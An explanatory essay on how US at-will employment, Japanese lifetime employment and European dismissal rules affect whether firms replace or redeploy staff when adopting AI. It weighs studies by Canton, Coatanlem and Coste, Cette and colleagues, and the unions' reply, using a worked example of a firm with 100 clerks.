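# How national employment institutions shape the way firms hand work to AI

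## What at-will and lifetime employment require of a firm

When an AI system can do part of a job, the employer has to decide what happens to the person who was doing it. Countries differ in how much of that decision they leave to the employer. Their employment institutions, meaning the laws, court rulings and customs that govern how firms hire people and end their employment, make some choices quick and cheap and others slow or very expensive. Comparisons often pair the United States, where the typical employee works "at will", with Japan, where large companies have practised "lifetime employment" for decades.

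Suppose an insurance company has sixty back-office employees who check claim forms against invoices and identity papers and send back whatever does not match, and an AI system can now do most of that checking. The company can dismiss some or all of the sixty, redeploy them to other work in the company, stop hiring and let the office shrink by attrition as people retire or resign, or leave everything as it is.

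How many people the insurer needs depends largely on what the software does. Augmentation means AI helps someone who still does the task, for example by flagging doubtful claims for a person to decide. Automation means AI does the task in the person's place, in this case by settling the claim. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little human direction, which here might mean opening the file, writing to a hospital for a missing invoice and then paying out. The insurer may still want all sixty people if the software only augments their work, but agents may leave it with fifty too many, and then the rules on dismissal start to matter.

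### At-will employment

In the United States, an employer may by default dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, and the worker may leave on the same terms. *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) describes employees without a written contract as open to dismissal "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all". The rule is a presumption, so employers and workers can agree to other terms, but few do. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with high-level employees, while union agreements usually allow dismissal only for cause, which generally includes economic necessity.

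Federal statutes limit at-will employment by forbidding employers to dismiss someone because of race, religion, sex, national origin or disability, or for being over 40. They also forbid retaliation against people who use certain legal rights. State courts have added three exceptions. Under the public-policy exception, an employer may not punish a worker for behaviour the law wants to encourage. Nicolet College's *Employment at Will*, a textbook chapter, gives as examples refusing to break a law, exercising a legal right and performing a legal duty. Under the implied-contract exception, an employer's conduct can amount to a promise. If a company has only ever dismissed people for just cause, a worker dismissed without it may have a claim. A minority of states also recognise an implied duty of good faith, which an employer would breach by, say, firing a salesperson to avoid paying a commission.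 Thomson Reuters counts 42 states with the public-policy exception and 44 with the implied-contract one, though tallies vary.

None of these exceptions stops the insurer from replacing its claims checkers with software. Replacement by AI is not a prohibited reason for dismissal in the United States, as The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do* (2026) notes in reporting Chinese rulings that went the other way. The exceptions do affect how the insurer chooses whom to dismiss. If it keeps the twenty youngest checkers and dismisses the other forty, it risks an age-discrimination suit. That risk is one reason American firms often offer severance pay in return for a signed promise not to sue, although no federal law requires them to pay any.

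The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires most employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 calendar days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, according to the US Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*. The guidance site PolicyRisk lists the thresholds as 50 jobs when a facility or operating unit shuts, and otherwise 500 jobs at a single site, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the workforce there. So the insurer would have to give notice if it shut the whole office of sixty. If it dismissed forty and kept the office open, federal law would not require notice, though some states have their own rules.

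The act is weakly enforced. The Department of Labor cannot seek damages for workers, who have to go to court themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* also notes exemptions for events such as unforeseeable business circumstances, though a planned software roll-out is unlikely to qualify. Workers who get no notice can recover at most 60 days of back pay and benefits, according to J. J. Keller's *WARN* (2026), so a company that doesn't want to wait can in effect skip the notice by paying each worker about two months' wages.

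Montana is the only state that has replaced the at-will default. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Elements of wrongful discharge* (2023), a discharge is wrongful if the employee has finished probation and the employer lacked good cause. This protection is limited because good cause is broad. *Montana is the only state prohibiting at-will employment after probation* (2026), by the software vendor Teambridge, summarizes it as including failure to do the job, disruption of the business and "other legitimate business reasons". An insurer that dismissed claims staff because software now reads the claims would have a fair argument that it had such a reason.

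### Lifetime employment as a custom

Lifetime employment in Japan is a set of practices that no statute requires. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Employment Guidelines*, a digest of court rulings for new and foreign companies, describes the typical pattern. Each year a company recruits a group of new graduates. It sets no limit on their duties or place of work, moves them widely between departments and related firms, raises their pay and rank as their skill and experience grow, and keeps them until a fixed retirement age. Specialists call this membership-type employment, in which a person joins the company and the company then decides what work they do. In job-type employment, the contract names a post.

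The pattern dates from after the First World War, when the big conglomerates began to recruit school leavers, train them in-house and keep them for whole careers, according to *The Evolution of Employment Forms and Labor Policies in Modern Japan* (2018), a lecture from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT). After the Second World War, company unions bargained for wages that were based on age and number of dependants and had little to do with the work itself. When pay depends on the person rather than the job, a company can move a claims checker to another department without working out a new wage.

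If the company's rules of employment provide for transfers and the worker has no agreement limiting job or location, the employer can usually order a move without the worker's consent. In the Toa Paint case, a salesman in Kobe refused a posting to Nagoya because he would have had to live apart from his family. The company dismissed him, and in 1986 Japan's Supreme Court upheld both the transfer and the dismissal. Courts do block transfers in extreme cases. One company moved a technology development manager to waste collection after he turned down an offer of voluntary retirement. In 2000 an Osaka court struck down the transfer because the company had no business need for it and the court considered it harassment.

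The ministry's guidelines describe the customary order of steps companies take when business is bad. Companies first cut overtime and reduce or cancel recruitment, close temporarily, or transfer staff, sometimes to related firms. If they still need to cut jobs, they offer a voluntary retirement programme, with extra pay for those who agree to leave early. They consider dismissals only after that. An American employer with the same surplus of claims checkers may start with dismissals.

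### The law on dismissal in Japan

An employer in Japan must give 30 days' notice or pay 30 days' wages instead (Nishimura & Asahi). The harder requirement is Article 16 of the Labour Contracts Act, under which a dismissal needs "objectively reasonable grounds" and must be "appropriate in general societal terms" (Japanese Law Translation, *Labor Contract Act*, 2007). Otherwise it is an abuse of the employer's right and has no effect, so the worker keeps the job. The reason must hold up from a third party's point of view, not just the employer's (Miyake & Partners, *Terminating Employment*, 2025).

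Poor performance seldom meets this standard for career staff. After the games company Sega dismissed employees whose evaluations put them in the bottom tenth, a Tokyo court ruled in 1999 that a low relative ranking did not prove they were markedly inefficient or unable to improve, and that the company could still have trained them. An insurer could not easily avoid the rules by dismissing its claims checkers for being slower than the software.

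JILPT's *Japan's Employment System* (2018) argues that lifetime employment alone does not explain Japan's law against abusive dismissal. Lower courts developed the rule in the 1950s, without much reference to lifetime employment, when other countries were also moving against dismissal without cause; West Germany passed its own act in 1951. The Supreme Court confirmed the doctrine in the 1970s, and legislators wrote it into statute in 2003 and moved it to its present place in 2007. JILPT notes that the United States is the outlier among developed Western countries. This seems right, and it means that comparing the two countries makes Japan's statute look more unusual than it is.

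The rules on economic dismissal, the ones that matter for AI, do draw on the custom of lifetime employment. They date from the 1970s, when companies shed staff after the oil crises. In its 1979 Toyo Sanso ruling, the Tokyo High Court reasoned that employers' freedom to dismiss for business reasons needs limits because Japanese workers plan their lives expecting a permanent job. Courts came to weigh four factors together: whether the company needed to reduce staff, made a serious effort to avoid dismissals, chose the people fairly, and followed a proper procedure. Legislators left these factors out of the statute, and as of 2018 no Supreme Court decision had confirmed them.

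Judges mostly defer to management on whether a company needs to cut staff. A few have required that the company face bankruptcy, but others have accepted cuts in a single division to make a business more competitive, even when the company as a whole was not in trouble. A profitable insurer with a new AI system therefore seems able to argue that it needs to cut staff. But a company weakens its case if its other actions are inconsistent with that need. Credit Suisse lost in 2011 after it closed a line of business and dismissed the staff, partly because it had hired four new people right after offering voluntary retirement to four others, and had then raised salaries. An insurer that dismissed its checkers and kept recruiting for other offices could expect the same objection.

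A large company has the most to prove about its efforts to avoid dismissals. Courts have often found an abuse of rights where the employer had not considered transfers or voluntary retirement, but the duty depends on circumstances. Toyo Sanso, an industrial gas producer, dismissed everyone in its loss-making acetylene division and still won its case, because its other divisions already had surplus staff and a company-wide retirement offer might have drawn away the skilled workers it needed in its oxygen business. An insurer with vacancies in several of its dozens of departments would find it harder to justify not offering transfers.

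In Japan, an employer must choose whom to lay off by objective standards. Courts have accepted disciplinary record, length of service and age, though an American employer that selected by age would risk a lawsuit. Judges have often held that even an employer with no union agreement must explain why, when and how it plans to cut jobs, and must consult in good faith.

Courts apply all four tests less strictly to job-type staff. They have more readily accepted a dismissal when a company hired someone in mid-career for one post and then abolished it, and they expect less effort at redeployment from companies that recruit this way and offer a decent retirement package. In 2000, for example, a court let a Singaporean bank dismiss the staff of its Osaka branch, noting that the Tokyo branch was small, the work was specialised, and the bank had offered extra pay and help with finding new jobs. Two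 people in the claims office could therefore have quite different protection against dismissal, depending on whether the company had hired them for a specific post.

Few disputes reach a judgment, and most end in a payment long before that. In 2011, by the ministry's count, Japanese courts received 926 new suits over dismissal and similar matters and delivered 284 verdicts, 148 of which upheld the claim. The number of new suits was similar in 2022, at 962, according to a later ministry briefing, 厚生労働省's *労使双方が納得する雇用終了の在り方について* (2024). JILPT notes that conciliation, labour tribunals and court settlements all routinely produce payments, although proposals to write a buy-out into law failed in 2003 and 2007.

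The best measure of what Japan's dismissal rules cost a firm is the payment it makes to get a worker to leave. In practice, Japanese firms dismiss workers by paying them to resign, as Mitsuru Katagiri notes in *解雇規制のマクロ経済インパクト* (片桐 2025), a study of the economic effects of dismissal regulation. He puts the average extra payment at about a year's salary, though small firms often pay less than a few months' worth and large ones sometimes pay two years' or more. This payment is the main part of the restructuring cost, the total price of removing a post, which also includes notice, negotiation and any litigation. Workers have reason to hold out for it because much of what they know may be firm-specific skill, which is worth more at their present company than anywhere else. Research that Katagiri reviews finds that years with one employer add almost nothing to wages in the United States but a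 good deal in Japan. A claims checker who has spent twenty years learning one insurer's products and people takes a real loss on leaving.

### Who is outside the system

Japanese statistics divide employees into regular and non-regular. For analysis, 厚生労働省's *労働経済白書* (2025), the labour ministry's annual white paper, counts as regular those who have an open-ended contract, work full time and work directly for the company that pays them, along with anyone whose workplace calls them regular staff. The non-regular are part-timers, fixed-term staff, agency workers and the like. In July 2026 Japan had 37.36 million regular and 21.43 million non-regular employees, according to the monthly Labour Force Survey, 総務省統計局's *労働力調査(基本集計)* (2026), so 36.5 per cent of employees were outside the core of the system. In the survey's more detailed edition for July to September 2025, 総務省統計局's *労働力調査(詳細集計)* (2025),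 only about 8 per cent of non-regular workers said they had taken the work mainly because they could not find a regular job, and many more wanted hours that suited them.

Non-regular workers still have less protection. An employer can let a fixed-term contract run out unless repeated renewals have given the worker good reason to expect another, and the guidelines list ending non-regular contracts among the steps companies take before they dismiss regular staff. If twenty of the insurer's sixty checkers are agency workers, the company can probably automate those twenty jobs without having to meet the four tests.

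Article 16 also binds small firms, but they lack the custom of lifetime employment and the means to carry it out. A company of thirty people has no other department to send a bookkeeper to. It is therefore unclear how many workers have ever had lifetime employment in the full sense. Modern Diplomacy's *The New Face of Work in a Post-Lifetime Employment Japan* cites Ono's 2006 estimate that about 20 per cent of Japanese workers stay with one company for 30 years. His figure for male graduates in large firms was 55 per cent.

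Companies have meanwhile been trying out job-type employment. The 関西経済連合会's *企業と労働市場の関係性の変化を踏まえた雇用・労働政策に関する意見* (2025), a policy paper from the employers' federation of the Osaka region, lists it among the personnel systems now spreading as firms struggle to find staff. Adoption is more limited than the talk suggests. *AI 時代に求められるのは「ジョブ型」よりも「スキル型」雇用* (白石 and 岩井, 2026), an article from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, cites a 2023 economy ministry survey in which 23.7 per cent of companies applied job-type employment to all their staff, while most confined it to managers, specialists and other groups. The article does not make clear whether that is a share of all companies or only of those that had adopted the system, in which case a smaller share of all companies would have applied it to everyone. It also questions whether fixed job descriptions suit a period of rapid automation. In 2018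 call-centre software suggested answers to a human operator. By November 2025 SoftBank, a telecoms group, and its partner Gen-AX had announced a system that completes conversations with customers by itself. Change at that speed makes a contract that names the operator's duties out of date, unlike a membership contract.

### What the OECD index measures

Economists who compare many countries usually use an index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It measures the strictness of employment protection legislation (EPL), the rules that make dismissal slower or costlier. Experts read each country's statutes, case law and collective agreements and score a list of items from 0 to 6, where 6 is the strictest. For regular workers, the items include the steps an employer must take before giving notice, the length of notice and amount of severance after nine months, four years and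 twenty years of service, the definition of unfair dismissal, and a dismissed worker's chance of getting the job back. Weighted averages of the item scores give the country's overall score, with further items for collective dismissals and a separate score for temporary contracts.

The United States scores lowest among OECD countries on employment protection for regular workers. Japan scores somewhat below the OECD average, despite its reputation for lifetime employment, because of how the scoring works. Notice and severance pay both count toward the score, and Japan rates as lenient on both. Its law requires only 30 days' notice, whether the employee has served one year or twenty, and no severance pay.

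The index leaves out the year's salary that companies typically pay to get someone to leave, because no law prescribes it. It also leaves out the habit of trying transfers and a hiring freeze first, and the damage a large employer would do to next spring's graduate recruitment if it became known for sackings. A single national score covers both a bank with 30,000 staff and a workshop with eight, and someone has to turn "appropriate in general societal terms" into a score out of six. The index also omits unemployment benefits and retraining, so Danish flexicurity, which pairs easy dismissal with generous support, looks simply lenient.

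The score is a fairly good guide to what a US employer may do, but for Japan it mostly describes the law. A large Japanese insurer deciding what to do with sixty claims checkers would consider the custom of lifetime employment at least as much. Anyone who uses the index to explain why firms adopt AI faster in one country than in another is missing data on that custom.

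## The view that dismissal costs slow the move to AI

A company gains less from software that can do its employees' work if dismissing them is expensive. Several European officials and economists think this helps explain why European companies are slow to adopt AI. In November 2025 Marc Lemaître, who heads the European Commission's research directorate, told a conference that the high cost of restructuring "might also be part of the explanation" for Europe's reluctance to pursue disruptive innovation, according to Science|Business. The following month, the OECD (2025) argued in its *Economic Outlook* that firms hesitate to try radical new technologies when shedding staff is expensive. It accepted that secure jobs can also raise productivity by encouraging training, but wanted governments to strike a better balance.

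### Why AI makes dismissal costs matter

Erik Canton, deputy chief economist of Lemaître's directorate, has set out the argument in most detail. In *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* ("Dutch dismissal protection may slow the adoption of AI"), Canton (2026) first distinguishes inventing a technology from using it. The Netherlands is among Europe's leaders in innovation, yet only about 13 per cent of Dutch firms use AI. Dutch firms can buy the same software as anyone else, so he looks for the obstacle inside the firm.

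Installing AI is rarely enough to make it profitable. A firm also has to change its processes, divide tasks differently, retrain people and sometimes cut posts. The more staff it already has, the more it has to rearrange. If cutting posts is expensive, that expense adds to the cost of adopting AI. The firm will still go ahead when the gain is very large, but it will pass up a moderate gain that a firm with lower dismissal costs would take.

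Canton develops this into a formal model in a longer paper, *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026). Firms in the model differ in productivity, and the cost of restructuring raises the productivity a firm needs for adoption to be worthwhile. If that cost grows with the size of the workforce, even a very productive large firm may do best not to adopt. The argument has limits, because some firms that adopt end up with more staff, as lower costs bring in more business. An insurer that settles claims faster and wins new customers as a result may need all its staff, and it can then ignore the cost of dismissal.

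Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste focus on a different expense, the cost of winding up a failed project. Companies often hire people to try something new, and many of these attempts fail. If a company hired 100 people at 60,000 euros a year each and had to let them all go, this would cost 3.5 million euros at the US average that Coatanlem and Coste (2025) calculate in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, and 15.5 million at their German average. They think large European companies therefore keep to small improvements in products they already know.

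Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind (2010), in *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, found that risky, innovative industries are smaller in countries with strict employment protection. In their model, a firm chooses between a safe technology, whose productivity it knows in advance, and a risky one. If the risky one turns out badly, the firm has to shed workers, so expensive dismissals push it towards the safe choice. AI agents are a risky choice in this sense. If an insurer pays its claims checkers to leave and then finds that the agent mishandles a tenth of the claims, it has to hire people again and so pays for both the dismissals and the rehiring.

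### A firm with 100 clerks

An invented example illustrates how much these costs matter. A firm employs 100 clerks at 60,000 euros a year each, and AI can do the work of 40 of them. The AI costs 2 million euros to set up and 15,000 a year to run for each post it covers. The firm looks five years ahead and does not discount later years.

Suppose the firm dismisses 40 clerks at the start. It saves 45,000 a year on each post, which is 9 million over five years, or 7 million after the set-up cost. It must also pay the restructuring cost. If removing a post costs 0.3 years' salary, the 40 departures cost 0.72 million and the firm gains 6.28 million. If it costs 2.6 years' salary, Canton's figure for the Netherlands, they cost 6.24 million and the firm gains only 0.76 million.

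The AI has to save at least 13,600 euros per post per year to pay for itself when dismissals cost 0.3 years' salary, and at least 41,200 when they cost 2.6, which is the higher threshold in Canton's model. The firm with expensive dismissals recovers its money after about four and a half years, compared with one and a half for the firm with cheap dismissals. Nobody buying AI today can be confident that a system will still be in use after that long. Over three years, the firm with cheap dismissals would gain 2.68 million euros and the firm with expensive ones would lose 2.84 million.

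Besides dismissing people or doing without AI, the firm could install the AI, keep everyone and not replace those who leave. Say five clerks leave at the start of each year. The firm saves five salaries in the first year, ten in the second and so on, a total of 75 worker-years, or 4.5 million. The AI costs 5 million, including the set-up, so the firm loses 0.5 million. But it also has 125 worker-years of surplus staff, and whatever they produce in other work is a gain to set against the loss.

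A firm does better to redeploy the clerks than to dismiss them if each one adds enough value a year in the new job. When a dismissal costs 0.3 years' salary, each must add about 54,000 euros a year, nearly a clerk's full pay, and few firms will have forty such posts open. When a dismissal costs 2.6 years' salary, each must add about 10,000 euros, which almost any useful work would achieve.

In this example, then, high dismissal costs give the firm a strong reason to keep its clerks while it adopts AI, but no reason to go without AI, because each surplus clerk needs to add only 4,000 a year for the firm to do better than it does now. The case for slower adoption is stronger when the AI saves less. If running it cost 30,000 per post, a firm facing Dutch costs would lose 2.24 million by dismissing people, and would come out ahead by keeping them only if each added at least 28,000 a year. A firm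 that could remove posts for 0.3 years' salary would gain 3.28 million from layoffs and would not need to find other work for anyone.

Staff turnover also matters. If ten clerks left each year instead of five, all forty posts would be gone by the fourth year. The firm would gain 3.4 million without dismissing anyone, even if the surplus clerks did nothing in the meantime.

### What it costs to remove a post

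Canton's figure of 2.6 years comes from Coatanlem and Coste, whose averages are the main source for the claim that dismissal costs in Europe and the United States are far apart. They examined about 250 restructuring plans of listed companies. For each plan, they looked for the number of jobs cut in a given country and the cost of the departures reported to shareholders, excluding write-offs of factories and equipment. They divided the cost by the number of jobs and then by the company's average salary. Infineon, a German chipmaker, announced 500 job cuts in Germany in 2024 and reported 140 million euros in costs. That is 280,000 euros per job, or about 50 months of its average gross salary.

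They kept only the plans that seemed reliable and averaged them by country, giving more weight to larger plans. In the example above, each month of salary adds 0.2 million to the cost of removing forty posts, so their averages directly affect the firm's result.

| Country | Plans in the average | Cost per post, in months of salary (Coatanlem and Coste) | Firm's five-year result from dismissing 40 clerks, in millions |
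|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 | +6.3 |
| United States | 22 | 7 | +5.6 |
| Sweden | 16 | 10 | +5.0 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 | +3.4 |
| Germany | 18 | 31 | +0.8 |
| Netherlands | 17 | 31 | +0.8 |
| France | 15 | 38 | −0.6 |
| Italy | 16 | 52 | −3.4 |
| Spain | 12 | 63 | −5.6 |

So the 0.3 years in the example is the Danish cost. At the American average of about 0.6 years, the firm is left with 5.6 million, which is still a large return.

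A few large plans can move a national average a long way, since the range within a country is wide: from 0.6 to 60 months per job in the Netherlands, and from 2 to 157 in Spain. Coatanlem and Coste say that several of their estimates are higher than what they have seen in business; for Italy they would have expected 24 to 30 months. Novo Nordisk, however, cut 2,300 jobs in Denmark in two rounds and reported no restructuring cost, as did three other Danish companies. Coatanlem and Coste found this surprising but included such plans, which lowers the average. For American companies they had to estimate average pay from the median, and many of the plans also covered staff in other countries. They also advocate easing dismissal rules for the highest earners. None of this seems likely to close a gap as wide as the one between 7 months and 31, but it does make the exact figures unreliable.

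It is less clear that the law causes the gap. Georgieff (2026), in *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, a chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook*, reports that the rules in OECD countries require an average of a little under three months' notice and a little under four months' severance pay for a worker with twenty years' service. Employers who dismiss many people at once usually have to consult a third party or get its approval first, and they wait 30 days on average before they can give notice, against 9 days for an individual dismissal. In the example, keeping forty clerks for another 30 days costs about 0.2 million. These legal minimums are far below 31 months' pay. Much of the rest must come from bargaining, in which unions and staff ask for more because the employer wants to avoid a court case, a strike or a year of delay. The law strengthens their bargaining position,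 but so does a strong union, so payments might fall by less than a government hoped if it relaxed the law.

Coatanlem and Coste did not study Japan. The nearest figure is Katagiri's estimate of what firms pay for a resignation, typically a year's salary and sometimes two or more at large firms. If the firm in the example paid one year's salary, it would gain 4.6 million from dismissing its clerks. If it paid two, it would gain 2.2 million. On cost alone, Japan would fall between Sweden and Germany. The comparison is loose because Katagiri's figure leaves out notice and litigation, but it suggests that money is not the main thing keeping large Japanese firms from dismissing workers. Custom and the courts' insistence that firms try transfers first probably matter more.

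### Whether firms under stricter rules use less AI

Canton tested the argument with a 2025 Eurobarometer survey of almost 15,000 firms in Europe and beyond. He matched the answers to the OECD's score for the strictness of each country's rules on collective dismissals. His regressions cover 12,096 firms and control for productivity, sector, size, exports and how easily firms could find people with the right skills. A one-unit rise in the strictness score is associated with a 9.5 percentage point lower probability of using AI. For cloud computing, the probability is 1.9 percentage points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

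He takes the contrast as support for his explanation, because a firm can move its files to a cloud provider without changing anyone's job, whereas AI changes who does what. He also finds that the differences between countries are much larger among big firms than among small and medium-sized ones. This fits his explanation, since large firms have more people to rearrange and are more likely to dismiss enough of them at once to come under the rules on collective dismissal. Start-ups, which have no old structure to dismantle, are 17 percentage points more likely than other firms to use AI. They are also 10 points more likely to use cloud computing, so part of their lead in AI comes from a general liking for new technology.

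But Canton's table has a third result, which his article does not discuss. The effect for digital security is −0.099, slightly larger than for AI. Installing security software and training people to use it may change who can open which files, but it rarely leaves anybody without work. If dismissal costs held back only the technologies that require reorganisation, the effect for digital security should be similar to the effect for cloud computing, and it isn't. Canton appears to count digital security among the technologies that require reorganisation, which is hard to defend.

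This weakens his explanation more than it weakens the correlation. Countries with strict dismissal rules may share another trait, such as more old family firms or more cautious managers, that makes companies slow to adopt both AI and digital security. But that wouldn't easily explain why companies in these countries use cloud computing nearly as much as companies elsewhere. Neither explanation fits all three numbers. The test is also weaker than the number of firms suggests. Every firm in a country has the same strictness score, so Canton is comparing a limited set of countries, which differ in many ways that his controls leave out.

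It is also unclear whether the regressions include Japanese firms. Canton refers to the OECD countries in his longer paper, but his article gives no list, and its charts show only the United States, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. Even if Japanese firms are included, the OECD score doesn't capture the custom of lifetime employment, so the result is best read as one about Europe.

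Gilbert Cette, Giuseppe Nicoletti and Océane Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, deal more carefully with other differences between countries. They use Eurostat's survey of how firms use technology, for 24 industries in 15 EU countries in 2021 and from 2023 to 2025. They test whether strict countries fall further behind in industries with high staff turnover, not whether those countries use less AI overall. They reason that firms in these industries deal with the rules on hiring and firing more often. They measure turnover with American data, so that European rules cannot have influenced it. Because they compare industries within the same country, their results exclude anything that affects all Danish or all Italian firms equally.

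They find that strict countries fall further behind in those industries. When the combined measure of strictness and turnover is one standard deviation higher, a broad index of AI use is 0.49 standard deviations lower, and the share of firms with three or more kinds of AI is 0.54 standard deviations lower. The equivalent figures for staff training and expertise in information technology are about 0.2. This comparison probably overstates the relative importance of employment protection, though. Most of the variation in the combined measure comes from differences between whole countries and whole industries, which the method sets aside, so a full standard deviation is much larger than the differences used to make the estimate. The result holds when they drop countries one at a time or replace turnover with other measures of exposure to the rules.

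Strict dismissal rules are associated with narrower use of AI, but they had no statistically significant effect on the share of firms that use no AI. This is what we would expect if the cost of rearranging work were the obstacle, because a firm can let its clerks draft letters with a chatbot without cutting or reorganizing any jobs. It has to consider such changes only when it adds systems to read and settle claims.

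The choice of industries is harder to reconcile with the argument. In the worked example, a firm that loses ten clerks a year can shrink fast enough without dismissing anyone, but one that loses five cannot. Strict rules should therefore constrain an industry with high turnover less. Cette and colleagues have a partial answer, since their score also covers limits on temporary contracts, which matter more to employers who hire constantly. But that means some of what they measure is the difficulty of hiring. They also say that they cannot rule out every other cause.

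Eurostat asks firms about eight obstacles to using AI: cost, missing expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment, uncertain law, privacy, ethics, and not finding AI useful. Close to a fifth of firms report problems with expertise, data, compatibility or usefulness, and about 4 per cent cite cost. The list doesn't include the expense of dismissing people, so a manager worried about that could only have ticked "cost" or nothing.

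Canton's finding about firm size does not show up everywhere either. Ipsos (2026) reports that 75 per cent of large firms and 37 per cent of small ones in Denmark used AI in 2025, against 46 and 6 per cent in Poland. The gap is 29 percentage points among large firms and 31 among small ones. This comparison covers only two countries and does not adjust for the kinds of business in each. Still, small Polish firms have few posts to cut, so dismissal costs can hardly explain why they use AI less than small Danish firms do.

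### The trade unions' reply

The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), which represents unions in the member countries, rejects the whole argument. Its first response, TUAC (2025), blamed weak consumer spending and "excessive hurdle rates", the minimum returns that companies demand before they invest. Its longer reply, *Employment Protection Works* (May 2026), argues that the United States attracts more investment in AI because it has deep capital markets, investors who tolerate risk, strong universities and a long record of public spending on research. Europe has fragmented capital markets and little venture capital, the money that backs young companies. TUAC points out that the OECD has said much of this itself. It adds that countries with very different levels of job protection often have similarly low investment in AI, so easy dismissal cannot be what produces that investment.

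This is a good answer to Coatanlem and Coste, who write about research spending in technology and biotechnology. But they argue that venture capital is scarce partly because of dismissal costs. In their account, the cost of failure inside large European groups lowers the profits of European venture funds, so investors put their money elsewhere. They mostly infer this from their model of the firm, whereas if TUAC is right, it is easy to find countries with lenient dismissal rules and little AI investment.

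TUAC's case against Canton is weaker. An insurer in any rich country can pay a monthly fee for software that reads its claims, so it doesn't need venture capital. Capital markets may explain why few leading AI developers are European, but not why a Dutch company with plenty of money uses less AI than a Danish one. TUAC attributes companies' willingness to take risks mainly to finance, ownership and the quality of management. This is plausible, but TUAC does not test it against data on AI use.

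The unions themselves also cite an OECD study of Italy's 2015 reform, which weakened job protection in firms with more than 15 employees. Productivity in the affected firms rose by an average of 1 per cent a year over the next five years, while the share of income going to labour fell by up to 0.7 per cent. TUAC uses the study to argue that employers kept the gains. It may well be right, but to make that argument it has to accept that productivity rose.

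In the worked example, if the cost of removing a post falls from 2.6 years' salary to 0.3, the firm saves €5.52 million, all of which the forty clerks would otherwise have received. TUAC and Canton could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether the change is an improvement.

### What happened with earlier technologies

Comparisons between countries can't settle the question, because too much else differs. The United States offers a better test because courts in many states adopted exceptions to at-will employment in different years between the 1970s and the 1990s. Economists can compare firms in a state before and after its courts made dismissal riskier, and use firms in other states to estimate what would have happened anyway.

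Autor, Kerr and Kugler did this in 2007 with records of manufacturing plants. After a state adopted the exceptions, fewer workers moved in and out of jobs and fewer new firms opened. Plants invested more capital per worker, but their total factor productivity fell, meaning they got less output from a given amount of labour and capital. Georgieff lists the study among several that link dismissal rules to slower productivity growth, but Autor, Kerr and Kugler called their results tentative. They also found that employment grew strongly after the change, which their theory did not predict.

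A 2014 paper by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian seems to contradict this. They looked at patents in the same states and found that innovation increased, above all where courts adopted the good-faith exception. They argue that employees put more effort into risky ideas when the law stops an employer from dismissing someone who invents something valuable and keeping the proceeds. More recently, Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi found that firms facing higher dismissal costs under these laws developed more new production methods. Firms that cannot easily cut their workforce seem to look for ways to need less labour.

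The three studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they measure different things. A firm can invest in machinery and patent new methods yet still become less efficient for some years if it also keeps people it doesn't need. The good-faith exception is also too mild a restriction to be a good guide to the effect of 31 months' pay.

European evidence is similarly divided. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2021) compared 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found that firms installed fewer industrial robots where dismissal rules were strict. By contrast, *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) studied European reforms from 2000 to 2016 that made temporary workers much easier to hire and let go. After the reforms, the share of innovative firms that introduced new products rose by 15 per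 cent of its earlier level, while the share that specialised in new processes fell by 35 per cent. Much process innovation aims to cut labour costs, and firms had less reason to do this once labour became more flexible. If AI is mainly a way to save labour, this result implies that strict protection would encourage its use.

Expensive dismissals can make a firm less inclined to automate the work of the 40 clerks it already has, but more inclined to use automation instead of hiring new ones. Suppose the firm is growing, needs more clerks, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it will have to dismiss a new clerk within five years. If a dismissal costs 2.6 years' salary, this risk adds an expected 39,000 euros to the cost of hiring that clerk, or 7,800 a year. If a dismissal costs 0.3 years' salary, the risk adds 900 a year. The growing firm with costly dismissals would therefore pay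 more for AI than its competitor, as long as it used the AI to avoid hiring.

On this reading, strict dismissal rules slow the automation of occupied posts and speed up the automation of vacant ones. Evidence from earlier technologies is consistent with this, though no study has tested it directly for AI. If the reading is right, the effect of dismissal costs would depend a good deal on whether a firm is growing. Canton's and Cette's surveys record which firms use AI, but not whether they use it to replace staff or to avoid hiring.

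### Denmark

Supporters of the dismissal-cost argument most often cite Denmark as a model, because its flexicurity system combines easy dismissal with generous support. Canton argues that this shifts part of the risk of new technology from firms to society, which makes reorganisation cheaper for employers while preserving workers' trust in the system. He contrasts it with the Dutch system, which attaches protection to a particular job, and thinks that attaching it to the person would let firms change faster. The economist Philippe Aghion makes the same recommendation in an essay on interest.co.nz, proposing that the state cover displaced workers' salaries while they retrain and look for new work. Coatanlem and Coste would begin with the best-paid, such as the top tenth of earners, who seldom stay unemployed for long.

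Danish firms do use a lot of AI, as the Ipsos figures suggest. Denmark is also one of four countries in Cette and colleagues' data where more than 20 per cent of firms used at least three kinds of AI in 2025. In France, Italy, Greece, Latvia and Estonia, the share was under 10 per cent. Coatanlem and Coste add that private research spending in Denmark rose sharply after the flexicurity reforms.

One country is weak evidence, however. The other three above 20 per cent are Sweden, Belgium and Finland. By Coatanlem and Coste's own count, removing a post costs three times as much in Sweden as in Denmark, yet Swedish firms use AI just as widely. Besides welfare states, the Nordic countries share a long habit of using digital tools in business and government, and a Danish firm might have adopted AI early even under Dutch dismissal law. Canton's longer paper and the Cette study were both designed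 to separate out the effect of such national traits, with the limits already described. They support a modest version of the claim, that other things being equal, costly dismissals probably delay the broader uses of AI in firms that already have many people doing the work.

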